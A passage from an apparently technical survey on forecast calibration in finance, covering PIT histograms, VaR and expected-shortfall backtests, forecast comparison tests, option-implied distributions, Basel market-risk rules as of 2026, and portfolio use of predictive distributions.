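The four have nearly equal coverage, and ranking them by interval width gives the same order as the two proper scores. Comparing widths is fair only when coverage is similar, and even then it can mislead. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that are probabilistically calibrated on average yet narrower than the true distributions, and they conjecture that a sufficiently strict kind of calibration would rule this out.

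### The probability integral transform

A daily forecast distribution is different every day, so a tester needs a way to pool the days. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome,

$$z_t = F_t(y_t).$$

If the forecast is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, a return of −1.64% has a PIT value of 0.05 and a return of zero has a PIT value of 0.5. On a more volatile day, when the forecast standard deviation is 2%, a return of −1.64% has a PIT value of 0.21. If the forecast is a set of simulated outcomes, the rank of the real outcome among them is the equivalent of the PIT value.

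If the forecast is correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The PIT value is at most $p$ exactly when the outcome is at most the forecast $p$-quantile, which happens with probability $p$. A histogram of the values should therefore be flat, and the way it departs from flat helps diagnose errors. The table shows the share of PIT values in three parts of the range when both the forecast and the truth are normal.

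| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| Standard deviation a third too small | 20% | 13% | 20% | U |
| Standard deviation 50% too large | 3% | 30% | 3% | hump |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 18% | 4% | slopes down |

A flat histogram is not enough, because all four forecasters in the simulation above had one. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that if every one-day-ahead forecast is the true distribution given the past, the PIT values are also independent over time. They therefore also checked whether PIT values were correlated with their own past values. Correlation in the values suggests errors in the forecast mean, and correlation in their squared distances from the average suggests errors in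 the forecast volatility.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) tested four forecasts on 4,000 simulated days from a GARCH process with t-distributed shocks. For each day they computed the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast probability of a return no higher than the one that occurred. A calibrated forecast produces PITs with a flat histogram and no correlation across days. A normal distribution with a fixed variance produced too many PITs in the middle and at both ends of the histogram. The distribution of past returns made the histogram almost flat, but the PITs' squared distances from their mean were still strongly correlated from day to day because the forecast did not account for changes in volatility. A GARCH model with normal shocks removed the correlation but left a slight excess in the middle and at both ends, because its volatility was right and its tails were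 too thin. The correct model passed both checks.

The pattern was much the same on real S&P 500 returns from 1979 to 1995, with models estimated on the preceding years. GARCH removed the correlation, and t-distributed shocks improved the histogram slightly.

Even perfect forecasts do not give independent PIT values at longer horizons. Two-day-ahead forecasts made on successive days share one day of news, so their PIT values are correlated. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series into odd and even days and testing each set at half the usual significance level.

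The histogram also gives little information about the extreme tail. With ten bars and 2,500 days, a correct forecast has about 250 days in the lowest bar, give or take 15. If the 1% VaR has 50 exceptions instead of the expected 25, and the extra 25 losses would otherwise have fallen between the 1% and 10% quantiles, the lowest bar does not change.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against forecast probabilities. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, describe the usual version for quantiles:

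1. Take 100 evenly spaced quantile levels between 0 and 1.
2. For each level, find the share of outcomes that fell at or below the forecast quantile.
3. Plot these shares against the levels. A probabilistically calibrated forecast gives points close to the diagonal.
4. Average the absolute distances from the diagonal to get the quantile calibration error.

This is the PIT histogram in cumulative form, so it fails to detect the same faults. The calibration error is especially unsuitable for checking risk limits. If a forecast's only fault is a 2% exception rate at the 1% level, the difference of 0.01 contributes a squared error of only 0.0001 to the average.

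A conditional diagram is a stricter test. The tester fixes one level, such as 5%, and estimates how the actual 5% quantile of returns varies with the forecast quantile. Gneiting and Resin do this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. If the actual quantile is about −3% on days when the forecast is −2%, the curve lies below the diagonal at that point and the forecast is too optimistic. A constant forecast still passes, because its diagram is a single point on the diagonal.

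Sorting days by the forecast works for quantiles, means and event probabilities, but not for the variance. In the simulation above, the ideal forecaster always gives a variance of 1, but the outcomes on all those days together have a variance of 2 because the mean also changes from day to day. A check of the forecast variance would therefore reject the ideal forecaster. For daily returns, the mean moves so little that this error is small.

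### Counting exceptions

The oldest VaR tests look at a single quantile. Kupiec's test, published in 1995, compares the number of exceptions $N$ in $n$ days with the intended rate $\alpha$:

$$LR = 2\left[N \ln\frac{N/n}{\alpha} + (n-N)\ln\frac{1-N/n}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The statistic is zero if the observed rate equals $\alpha$ and grows with the difference between them. In long samples, a correct model produces a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so testers reject a model if its statistic exceeds that value.

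Over 250 trading days at the 1% level, a correct model has 2.5 exceptions on average. The statistic is 3.56 for six exceptions and 5.50 for seven, so the test rejects a model with seven or more. It also rejects a model with no exceptions, for which the statistic is 5.03. A correct model has no exceptions in 250 days 8% of the time, so in samples this short the test rejects correct models about 9.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

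The Basel traffic light uses the same count but penalises only an excess of exceptions. Over 250 days at the 1% level, up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The zone affects the bank's capital charge. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each zone.

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
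|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

Under the traffic light test, a model with twice the intended exception rate lands in the green zone 44% of the time, and one with three times the rate does so about one year in eight. Making the test stricter would not help much, since 11% of correct models already land in the yellow zone. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) cites a view that the traffic light is less a backtest than a check for too many exceptions. That seems right, because a green result is weak evidence that a model is correct.

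More data would help. Kupiec's test rejects a model with a true exceedance rate of 2% about 24% of the time after 250 days and about 78% of the time after 1,000. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, which is a long time to use a faulty model, and the model or the market will probably have changed by then.

### Exceptions that come together

The number of exceptions does not show whether they cluster. Ten exceptions in 1,000 days is exactly 1%, but if all ten came in the same fortnight, the bank could have run out of capital. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) calls VaR forecasts unconditionally calibrated if the exception rate is correct, and conditionally calibrated if the exceptions are also random over time.

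Christoffersen's 1998 test checks both the number of exceptions and whether they cluster. It compares the exception rate on days after an exception with the rate on all other days, and adds the result to Kupiec's statistic. The model fails at the 5% level if the sum exceeds 5.99. Suppose a model predicts exceptions on 1% of days, and 10 of 1,000 days are exceptions. If one of them comes the day after another, the sum is about 3.0 and the model passes. If two do, the sum is about 9.0 and the model fails.

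The test uses only the previous day's outcome, so it can miss exceptions that fall on alternate days of a crisis. It also has little chance of rejecting the constant forecast from the start of this section. If each day has a 95% chance of being the same kind, calm or turbulent, as the day before, the exception rate after an exception is 1.9%, almost double the intended rate. But a sample with ten exceptions contains only 0.19 back-to-back pairs on average, so most such samples contain none.

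The dynamic quantile test of Engle and Manganelli allows more information. For each day, let $h_t$ be one minus $\alpha$ if there was an exception and minus $\alpha$ otherwise. If the VaR is right, $h_t$ averages zero whatever was known beforehand. The tester chooses $k$ variables known the day before, including a constant, collects them in a vector $x_t$, and calculates

$$\frac{\left(\sum h_t x_t\right)^{\top}\left(\sum x_t x_t^{\top}\right)^{-1}\left(\sum h_t x_t\right)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} ,$$

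which in long samples follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. For the constant forecast, let $x_t$ be a constant and an indicator for turbulent days. In a typical 1,000 days there are no exceptions on the 500 calm days and ten on the 500 turbulent ones, where a correct model would have about five on each. The statistic is 10.1, compared with a threshold of 5.99.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, sort the common VaR tests by the information they use. Kupiec's test uses only a constant, Christoffersen's adds yesterday's exception, and the usual dynamic quantile test uses the last four days' exceptions. Another version also includes today's VaR. A model that passes one of these tests has therefore passed only for the variables that test uses. Adding many more variables doesn't solve this, because each one adds an effect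 to estimate from the few exceptions available.

Michańków's results show that one model can pass some of these tests and fail others. His recurrent network with a Student's t output had almost exactly the intended number of exceptions to its 1% VaR for the S&P 500, and it passed both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests at that level. At the 5% level it passed Kupiec's test but failed Christoffersen's, with a p-value of 0.016. (A p-value is the probability that a correct model would do at least as badly.) It also failed the PIT test of the whole distribution, with a p-value of 0.006. A risk manager who needs only the 1% VaR could still use this network.

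### Tests for expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) is harder to test than VaR because it depends on the size of the worst losses as well as their number. No loss function can correctly rank ES forecasts alone, but some can rank ES and VaR forecasts jointly. Most ES tests need a VaR forecast or some assumption that replaces it.

McNeil and Frey's test, from 2000, uses only exception days. It divides the difference between each day's return and its ES forecast by the forecast volatility or VaR, then uses resampling to test whether the average result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test can detect errors that VaR tests miss. For example, the 5% VaR from Michańków's network with a normal output had 121 exceptions in 2,487 days for the S&P 500, or 4.9%, and passed both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. The ES test rejected the model with a p-value of about 0.00001,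 presumably because the normal distribution underestimated losses beyond VaR.

Acerbi and Székely's 2014 conditional test divides the loss by the forecast ES on each exception day, averages these ratios, and subtracts the average from one. If the forecast ES is 3% and the exceptions are losses of 3%, 4% and 5%, the average ratio is 1.33 and the statistic is −0.33. A correct forecast gives zero on average, and a negative value means ES was too low. The test requires at least one exception and assumes that VaR has already passed its own test. Their later "minimally biased" test does not require exceptions.

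Du and Escanciano's test uses PIT values. At the 2.5% level, a PIT value of 0.02 counts as 0.2 of a violation and one of 0.005 counts as 0.8, so deeper losses weigh more. The test requires a full forecast distribution, which banks that report only VaR and ES don't supply.

Bayer and Dimitriadis use a regression instead. The equation, as given in *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), is

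$$y_t = a + b\,\hat e_t + u_t ,$$

where $\hat e_t$ is the ES forecast and the error $u_t$ has an ES of zero. A correct forecast has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The strict version of the test needs no VaR forecasts, but it has to estimate a quantile equation along the way, and a wrong quantile equation can shift $a$ and $b$ even when the ES forecasts are right.

All of these tests assume a sample of fixed length. A supervisor who repeats one every morning and acts on the first rejection will have far more than 5% false alarms. E-backtests are designed for continuous monitoring. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, start from an existing statistic for a loss $x$, with reported VaR $z$ and ES $r$ at confidence level $p$:

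$$e = \frac{\max(x-z,0)}{(1-p)(r-z)} .$$

The numerator of $e$ is the loss beyond VaR, and the denominator is the expected value of that loss according to the report. If VaR is right and ES is high enough, the expected value of $e$ is at most 1. The supervisor starts with a hypothetical capital of 1 and bets a small fraction $\lambda$ of it against the bank every day, which multiplies the capital by $1-\lambda+\lambda e$. If the reports are sound, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the supervisor checks.

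For example, let $p$ be 97.5%, VaR 2%, ES 2.5% and $\lambda$ 0.01. A day without an exception multiplies the capital by 0.99. A 4% loss has $e = 2/(0.025 \times 0.5) = 160$ and multiplies the capital by 2.59. Three such losses in 60 days bring the capital to 9.8. Four would bring it to 25.6, which is enough to reject the bank's ES.

This guarantee requires the reported VaR to be correct. Wang and Yu show that if an estimate is used instead, any error in it raises the average of $e$ above one, even when the ES report is exactly right. Counting losses beyond ES doesn't work either, because those losses can become larger without becoming more frequent. They instead assume that VaR follows a GARCH-type equation with unknown coefficients, calculate the capital for every allowed set of coefficients, and use the lowest result. This test needs no VaR reports, but it is more conservative, and its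 guarantee depends on the GARCH structure.

An e-backtest detects expected shortfall (ES) forecasts that are too low, but not ones that are too high. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) tests whether the forecasts make the best use of a large set of predictors. An ES forecast that is always double the correct value would pass an e-backtest but should fail this test. With so many predictors, the shrinkage that keeps the estimates stable also biases them, and the bias can dominate the test result unless the method corrects for it.

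### Comparing two forecasters, and then twenty

Calibration tests examine one forecast at a time. Researchers usually compare two forecasts with the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It takes the difference $d_t$ between the forecasts' scores on each day and divides the average difference by its standard error, adjusted for correlation between nearby days. A ratio beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

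Suppose the average difference is 0.02, the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 1,000 independent days. The standard error is 0.016, so the average difference is 1.26 standard errors from zero and the better score could be luck. It would take about 2,400 days for the same average difference to become significant. Comparing 1% VaR forecasts is harder still, because most of the information is in the few days with large losses.

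The result also depends on the score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes the Murphy diagram, a plot that shows whether the choice of score can change the ranking of two forecasters. The pinball loss weights all thresholds between forecast and outcome equally, while other valid losses for a quantile weight them differently. The diagram plots each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold. If one curve is never above the other, that forecaster is at least as good under every valid loss, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

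Comparing many models makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If 20 new models are all exactly as good as the benchmark and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly from it at the 5% level. Backtests have the same problem. If ten unrelated models all have a true exception rate of 2%, at least one will almost certainly fall in the green zone. The problem is smaller in practice because candidate models are usually variants of one another and fail on the same days, but a green result is still very weak evidence of calibration if a bank kept trying variants until it got one.

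The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, deals with this by testing all the models together. It first tests whether they all have the same expected score. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest, repeating until it can no longer reject. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With noisy data, the set may contain nearly every model because the data can't distinguish them. The procedure corrects only for the models on the list, so variants that a researcher tried and dropped beforehand still bias the comparison. It also does not test calibration.

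### Passing the test with the worst forecast

Dimitriadis and Puke compared 3,617 daily forecasts of the 1% VaR for S&P 500 futures between 2008 and the end of 2021. They also split each model's average pinball loss into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

A quantile regression of the returns on the forecasts gives recalibrated forecasts, which are used to split the loss into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration reduces the loss. Discrimination is the difference in loss between the best constant forecast and the recalibrated forecasts. Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast, which is 5.58 for every model here.

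| Model | Exceptions | Kupiec p-value | Dynamic quantile p-value | Pinball loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 0.137 | 0.002 | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 0.001 | 0.023 | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| HAR | 2.3% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |

Of historical simulation, GARCH and HAR, only historical simulation passes Kupiec's test, but it has by far the highest loss. HAR, which uses intraday prices, has the lowest loss and fails every test. HAR and GARCH are both significantly better than historical simulation under the Diebold-Mariano test, but not significantly different from each other. Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that backtests can give banks the wrong incentive, because they may accept a slow model that hardly reacts to a crisis and reject a well-informed one.

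Historical simulation passes partly because its forecasts barely move, and a nearly constant forecast is easy to calibrate on average. The dynamic quantile test rejects it, so the problem is mostly with tests that only count exceptions. The comparison also puts the other two models at a disadvantage. Both assume a normal distribution, and their coefficients are estimated on data from 2000 to 2007 and stay fixed through the 2008 crisis and after, while historical simulation updates its window every day. Using a fat-tailed distribution may not be enough to calibrate them, however, because an asymmetric GARCH model with t-distributed shocks still had exceptions on 2.0% of days.

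Miscalibration is easier to fix than a lack of information. Perfect recalibration would lower HAR's loss from 4.02 to 3.75 but historical simulation's only from 5.11 to 5.04, because recalibration cannot add information that a forecast lacks. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, since the regression is fitted and evaluated on the same days. A bank would do better to choose its model by score and then correct the level, for example with a conformal step, than to choose by backtest.

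Splitting the loss can also reveal differences that don't show in the total. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professionals' and consumers' inflation forecasts over 154 quarters. The overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.284), but the professionals' forecasts had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037).

Rankings by calibration can also be less stable than rankings by score. When Zhao and colleagues split the same dataset into training and test cases differently, the pretrained models' ranking by accuracy mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by coverage error often changed, especially in the worst region.

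## Using predictive distributions for prices, capital and portfolios

A calibrated forecast of a share's price is not enough to price an option on that share. Investors demand a premium for bearing risk, so a share usually costs less than its expected future value, and an option on it may not cost its expected payoff. The option prices in the first section equalled the average payoffs only because each share's current price equalled its mean future price.

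### From a forecast to a market price

Suppose the interest rate is zero and a share costs 100. In a month it will be worth 120 with probability 60% or 80 with probability 40%. Its expected value is 104, so the holder earns 4% on average for taking the risk. An option to buy the share at 100 in a month pays 20 or nothing, which averages 12, but its price is 10. A trader can buy half a share for 50 by borrowing 40 and putting in 10. In a month the half share is worth 60 or 40, and repaying the loan leaves 20 or nothing, the same as the option pays. If the option cost anything other than 10, traders could buy the cheaper of the two positions, sell the more expensive one and profit without risk.

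This calculation does not use the 60% probability. Raising that forecast to 70% would increase the expected payoff to 14, but the option would still cost 10 as long as the share cost 100. The option's price does depend on the spread of possible share prices, and would be 5 if those prices were 110 and 90.

Traders therefore price with a different set of probabilities, the risk-neutral distribution, under which every asset earns just the interest rate on average. For this share the risk-neutral probabilities are 50% and 50%, because those average 120 and 80 to 100, and the option's average payoff under them is 10. The pricing kernel links this distribution to the real one. If $p(x)$ is the real-world density of the outcome, $q(x)$ the risk-neutral density, $r$ the interest rate and $T$ the time to payment, the kernel and the price of a payoff $f$ are

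$$m(x) = e^{-rT}\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{price} = E_p[m(X)f(X)] .$$

In the example, the kernel is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 after a rise and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 after a fall. A claim that pays after a fall costs more than its expected payoff because investors are poorer then and value the money more.

### What option prices reveal

Real shares have many possible prices, so a trader can't solve for the risk-neutral probabilities from the share price alone. Breeden and Litzenberger showed in 1978 that option prices supply the rest. Let $C(K)$ be the price of the right to buy at $K$, called the strike. Then

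$$C(K) = e^{-rT}\int_K^\infty (x-K)\,q(x)\,dx, \qquad \frac{d^2C}{dK^2} = e^{-rT}q(K),$$

so the curvature of option prices across strikes gives the density.

The prices of three call options are enough to approximate the probability density of the final price near the middle strike. Suppose the interest rate is zero and calls with strikes 95, 100 and 105 cost 5.98, 2.79 and 0.98. A trader who buys the 95 and 105 calls and sells two of the 100 calls pays 5.98 − 5.58 + 0.98 = 1.38. The payoff is a triangle that peaks at 5 when the final price is 100 and is zero below 95 and above 105, so its area is 25. Dividing the cost by the area gives a density of 0.055, or about a 5.5% chance that the final price lies within half a point of 100.

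This method is sensitive to small pricing errors. With strikes one point apart, the same trade costs only about 0.06. If the middle option's quoted price is 0.05 too high, the cost falls by 0.10 to about −0.04, and the implied density is negative. Analysts therefore smooth the prices before estimating the density. They also have to assume a shape for the density beyond the lowest and highest strikes, as forecasters do beyond their outermost quantiles.

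Differences between the distribution implied by option prices and a model's forecast are hard to interpret. Suppose options imply a 5% chance that an index falls by more than 10% next month, while a model forecasts 2%. Either investors pay a large premium for crash insurance or the model underestimates crashes. If the true probability is 2%, someone who sells a contract paying 100 after such a fall collects 5, earns 3 a month on average, and loses 95 about one month in fifty. If it is 5%, the seller earns nothing on average. Five years of monthly data would not be enough to tell which is right, because even with a 5% monthly risk, about a fifth of samples that long would contain at most one such fall.

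A bank that trades options needs both the real-world and the risk-neutral distribution. It draws possible market moves for tomorrow from a real-world forecast, then revalues its options after each move with a risk-neutral model. Cai and colleagues point out that most modelling effort in derivatives goes into the risk-neutral part.

### Loans and insurance

A lender usually can't reproduce the payoffs of a small loan by trading other assets, so market prices don't determine the interest rate. The lender starts from the forecast distribution of losses and adds a charge for risk, which competition limits.

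Take 1,000 one-year loans of 100. Each has a 2% chance of default, in which case the lender recovers 40 and no interest. Funds cost the lender 3%. To break even on average, the interest $i$ on each loan must satisfy

$$0.98\,(100+i) + 0.02 \times 40 = 103 ,$$

which gives 4.29. A point forecast is enough to calculate this.

The lender also needs capital to survive bad years. Suppose it holds enough to cover losses above the average in 999 years out of 1,000, and its shareholders want 12% on that money instead of 3%. Each unit of capital then adds 0.09 to the right side of the equation. The amount of capital needed depends on whether defaults cluster in the same years. In the second forecast below, one year in ten is a recession with a default rate of 6.5%, and the other years have a rate of 1.5%, so the average is still 2%.

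| Forecast | Defaults in a 1-in-1,000 year | Capital per loan | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 35 | 0.90 | 4.37% |
| Recession one year in ten | about 84 | 3.84 | 4.64% |

The recession forecast quadruples the capital but raises the rate by only about a quarter of a point. An error in the mean affects the rate more. If the true default rate were 3%, the break-even rate before any charge for risk would be 4.95%. The shape of the distribution therefore matters much more for the lender's survival than for the price of the loan.

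Insurers set premiums in a similar way. One simple rule adds a fixed fraction of the standard deviation to the expected payout. The two policies in the first section both have an expected loss of 100, but the standard deviation is 995 for the policy covering the rare large loss and 300 for the other. Adding 1% of the standard deviation gives premiums of about 110 and 103.

### Expected shortfall in the Basel rules

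Bank regulators use the predictive distribution to set capital for trading losses. The Basel Committee's Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) replaces the 99% VaR in banks' internal models with the 97.5% ES. Under a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Under the fat-tailed t distribution from the first section they are 2.57 and 2.66, so fat tails raise capital somewhat more under the new measure.

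The rules also account for assets that take longer to sell by starting from the ES over ten days and adding more for risks with longer horizons. If the whole portfolio has a ten-day ES of 3, and the part that takes twenty days to sell has a ten-day ES of 2, the combined figure is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Banks must calibrate ES to a year of severe market stress, so required capital doesn't fall just because a volatility model forecasts a calm week. Better daily forecasts matter more for the backtests, where too many exceptions raise the multiplier on a bank's capital under the traffic-light test.

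In December 2026 the three largest Western jurisdictions were at different stages of implementing the Basel III market risk rules. The EU postponed them twice, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission could not delay them again. Instead of another delay, the Commission adopted temporary relief on 4 June 2026, to last three years from 1 January 2027. The European Parliament and the Council had three months, extendable to six, to object, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

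The main relief is a multiplier for banks whose requirements would rise, equal to the old requirement divided by the new one. A bank that needs 800 million under the old rules and 1,000 million under the new ones multiplies 1,000 million by 0.8, which brings its requirement back to 800 million. Under the European Banking Authority's guidance, EBA (2026), banks that choose this option keep calculating both figures, so for those with approved internal models, the older VaR-based models can keep determining capital until the end of 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls the step a delay, which is a fair description for these banks.

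European banks may not use the new internal models much. They can instead use a standardised approach, which relies on formulas set by regulators and not on a bank's own forecast distribution. Bautzer (2026) reported in October, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that the temporary relief had done little to encourage banks in Europe to use internal models. The EBA has suspended its comparison of banks' new models until it is clear which banks will adopt them. Permanent changes were still under discussion on 3 December, when Wilkes (2026) reported on the Commission's plans in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

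Britain was expected to apply the standardised approach in 2027 and internal models in 2028, according to the consultancy Iason (2026). American regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) says it would replace VaR with an ES-based measure that accounts better for tail risk. The OCC (2026), another of the regulators, set a comment deadline of 18 June. The lawyers Aschettino and Pippett, in *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, note that final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption.

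### Forecast scores and investment returns

The M6 competition is the most direct test so far of whether better forecast distributions lead to better returns for investors. It ran for twelve four-week periods from March 2022 and covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return would fall in each fifth of the ranking of all 100. They also submitted portfolio weights.

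The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, which is the CRPS applied to five ordered categories. The forecasting benchmark gave each category a 20% probability. It scores 0.24 if the asset ends in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 in the second or fourth and 0.08 in the middle, an average of 0.16. The organisers measured investment performance as return divided by its standard deviation, and the benchmark was an equal holding of all 100 assets.

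Of the 226 teams that entered, 163 started early enough for the overall ranking. Of these, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If success on one benchmark were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect about 11 teams to beat both. Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was 0.04.

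The gains in accuracy were also small, with none of the 11 teams improving on the benchmark's forecast score by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 better forecasters were overconfident. Outcomes they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they had forecast. The average of all 138 teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, as averages of forecasts often do.

The task itself probably explains part of the missing link between forecast scores and investment returns. A volatile stock is more likely than a calm one to finish in the top or bottom fifth. Suppose its true probabilities are 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30%. A team that forecasts these probabilities has an expected score of 0.183, which is 2.7% better than the 0.188 expected from equal probabilities (lower is better). But the forecast is symmetric, so it gives no reason to buy or sell the stock.

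The competition was also a noisy test, because the annual Sharpe ratio of any portfolio has a standard error of about 1 after a single year. Luck would therefore hide all but a very strong connection between forecast accuracy and investment performance. Many teams lost interest, and only 63 of the 226 sent new submissions for the last period. The teams also made little use of their own forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues found that the top 15 investors did not put more money into the assets that they forecast more accurately.

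### Probabilities and quantiles in portfolios

Two studies that build portfolios directly from probabilistic forecasts report better results. He, Lyu and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, forecast the probability that a US stock will beat the market next month, using 94 characteristics of each firm. If returns are normal, this probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_m}{\sigma}\right),$$

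where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_m$ are the expected returns of the stock and the market, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two returns. It can rank stocks differently from the mean. A stock that should beat the market by 1% with a standard deviation of 12% has a 53.3% chance of doing so, but one that should beat it by 0.6% with a standard deviation of 5% has a 54.8% chance.

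One strategy, tested from 1987 to 2020, bought the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted probabilities and sold short the tenth with the lowest. It first scaled each group to the same volatility, because a high probability often just means low volatility. The Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.27 to 1.51, about the same as for forecasts of expected returns. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 1.46, so the more complex networks added little. Combining both kinds of forecast gave 1.64 to 1.74, which suggests that the probabilities contain information that the expected returns lack.

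The scaling makes the strategy harder to carry out than it looks. If the top group has a volatility of 4% and the bottom group 8%, the investor holds two dollars of the top group for every dollar of the bottom group sold short, and has to finance the difference. The probability is also only one point on the forecast distribution, so the result is little evidence of the value of the rest.

A portfolio's risk depends on how its assets move together, which separate forecasts for each asset leave out. Two assets with a standard deviation of 10% each, held in equal parts, give a portfolio with 7.7% if their correlation is 0.2 and 9.5% if it is 0.8. Lin and Taamouti, in *Enhancing Portfolio Resilience to Systemic Risk*, deal with this in three steps:

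1. A neural network forecasts quantiles of the monthly return of each stock and of the market.
2. A copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution, supplies the dependence, and the researchers simulate joint returns from it.
3. An optimiser picks the weights with the highest expected return relative to risk in those simulations where the market falls below a threshold.

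They tested the method on nearly 600 US stocks with data from 1985 to 2021. It outperformed equal weights, standard optimised portfolios and a benchmark that simulated returns from a GARCH model with a copula. The lead was statistically significant and remained after trading costs. The GARCH benchmark is the most useful comparison because it also simulates returns instead of relying on historical averages. But the network also used firm characteristics, economic variables and industry, while a GARCH model relies mainly on past returns, so the extra information may explain as much of the gain as the method does.

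### Profit and risk control

Better predictive distributions may add little to profit. They mostly improve forecasts of the spread of returns, which don't tell an investor whether to buy or sell. The portfolios that Baruník and colleagues formed from tail quantiles earned no reliable profit among liquid stocks, and He and Zhang's trading rule lost heavily even though its forecasts had improved. An investor could use a spread forecast to trade options, but it would have to beat the forecast implied by option prices by enough to cover trading costs.

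I find this objection mostly right about profit, though it leaves out losses.

A forecast of spread is useful mainly for controlling losses. Suppose a fund wants to limit losses of more than 3% of its capital to 1% of days, in the market from earlier sections where half the days are calm and half turbulent. If it uses a constant 1% VaR of 3.08%, it invests 97% of its capital every day and loses more than 3% on 2% of turbulent days. If it uses the correct VaR of 3.49% on turbulent days, it invests only 86% on those days and loses more than 3% on 1% of them. With an average daily return of 0.03%, the smaller holding reduces the expected profit by about 0.003% of capital on each turbulent day. That difference would barely show up in a comparison of profits, although the change halves the number of breaches on turbulent days.

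Risk managers also use stress tests, which estimate the loss in a chosen scenario, such as a rise in interest rates. Cai and colleagues showed how a test that returns a single number can mislead. In their first example, a trader has sold a call option for about $44 on a share index that depends on oil prices, interest rates and credit spreads. If oil is unchanged and rates rise by 0.3 percentage points in a day, the standard test estimates a gain of $3, but the true expected result is a loss of $18. The test holds credit spreads fixed, but in this market they tend to narrow when rates rise, which lifts the index and hurts the seller of the option.

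In their second example, a trader deliberately exploits the gap. Four factors drive a simulated market of S&P 500 options, but the risk managers monitor only two. The trader builds a portfolio with up to $100 in long positions that gains or loses at most $3 in every scenario of the standard test, yet bets heavily on a third, unmonitored factor. Its true expected loss reaches about $20 in the worst scenario.

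Cai and colleagues replace the single number with a prediction interval for each scenario. One method applies adaptive conformal inference to quantile forecasts, and the other estimates quantiles from past days with similar market moves and conditions. For a day when neither monitored factor moves, the first method's 90% interval runs from −$6.2 to $10.5 for the trader's portfolio and from −$0.9 to −$0.3 for a comparison portfolio with little exposure to any of the four factors. Both portfolios look safe under the standard test, but the width of the first interval would alert a risk manager to a hidden bet.

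The risk manager doesn't need to know what the third factor is, because the intervals come from the gains and losses that today's holdings would have had on past days. However, the evidence comes from simulated markets in which the hidden factor moves every day. In a real market, if the factor had barely moved in the past data, the interval would be too narrow to reveal the bet.
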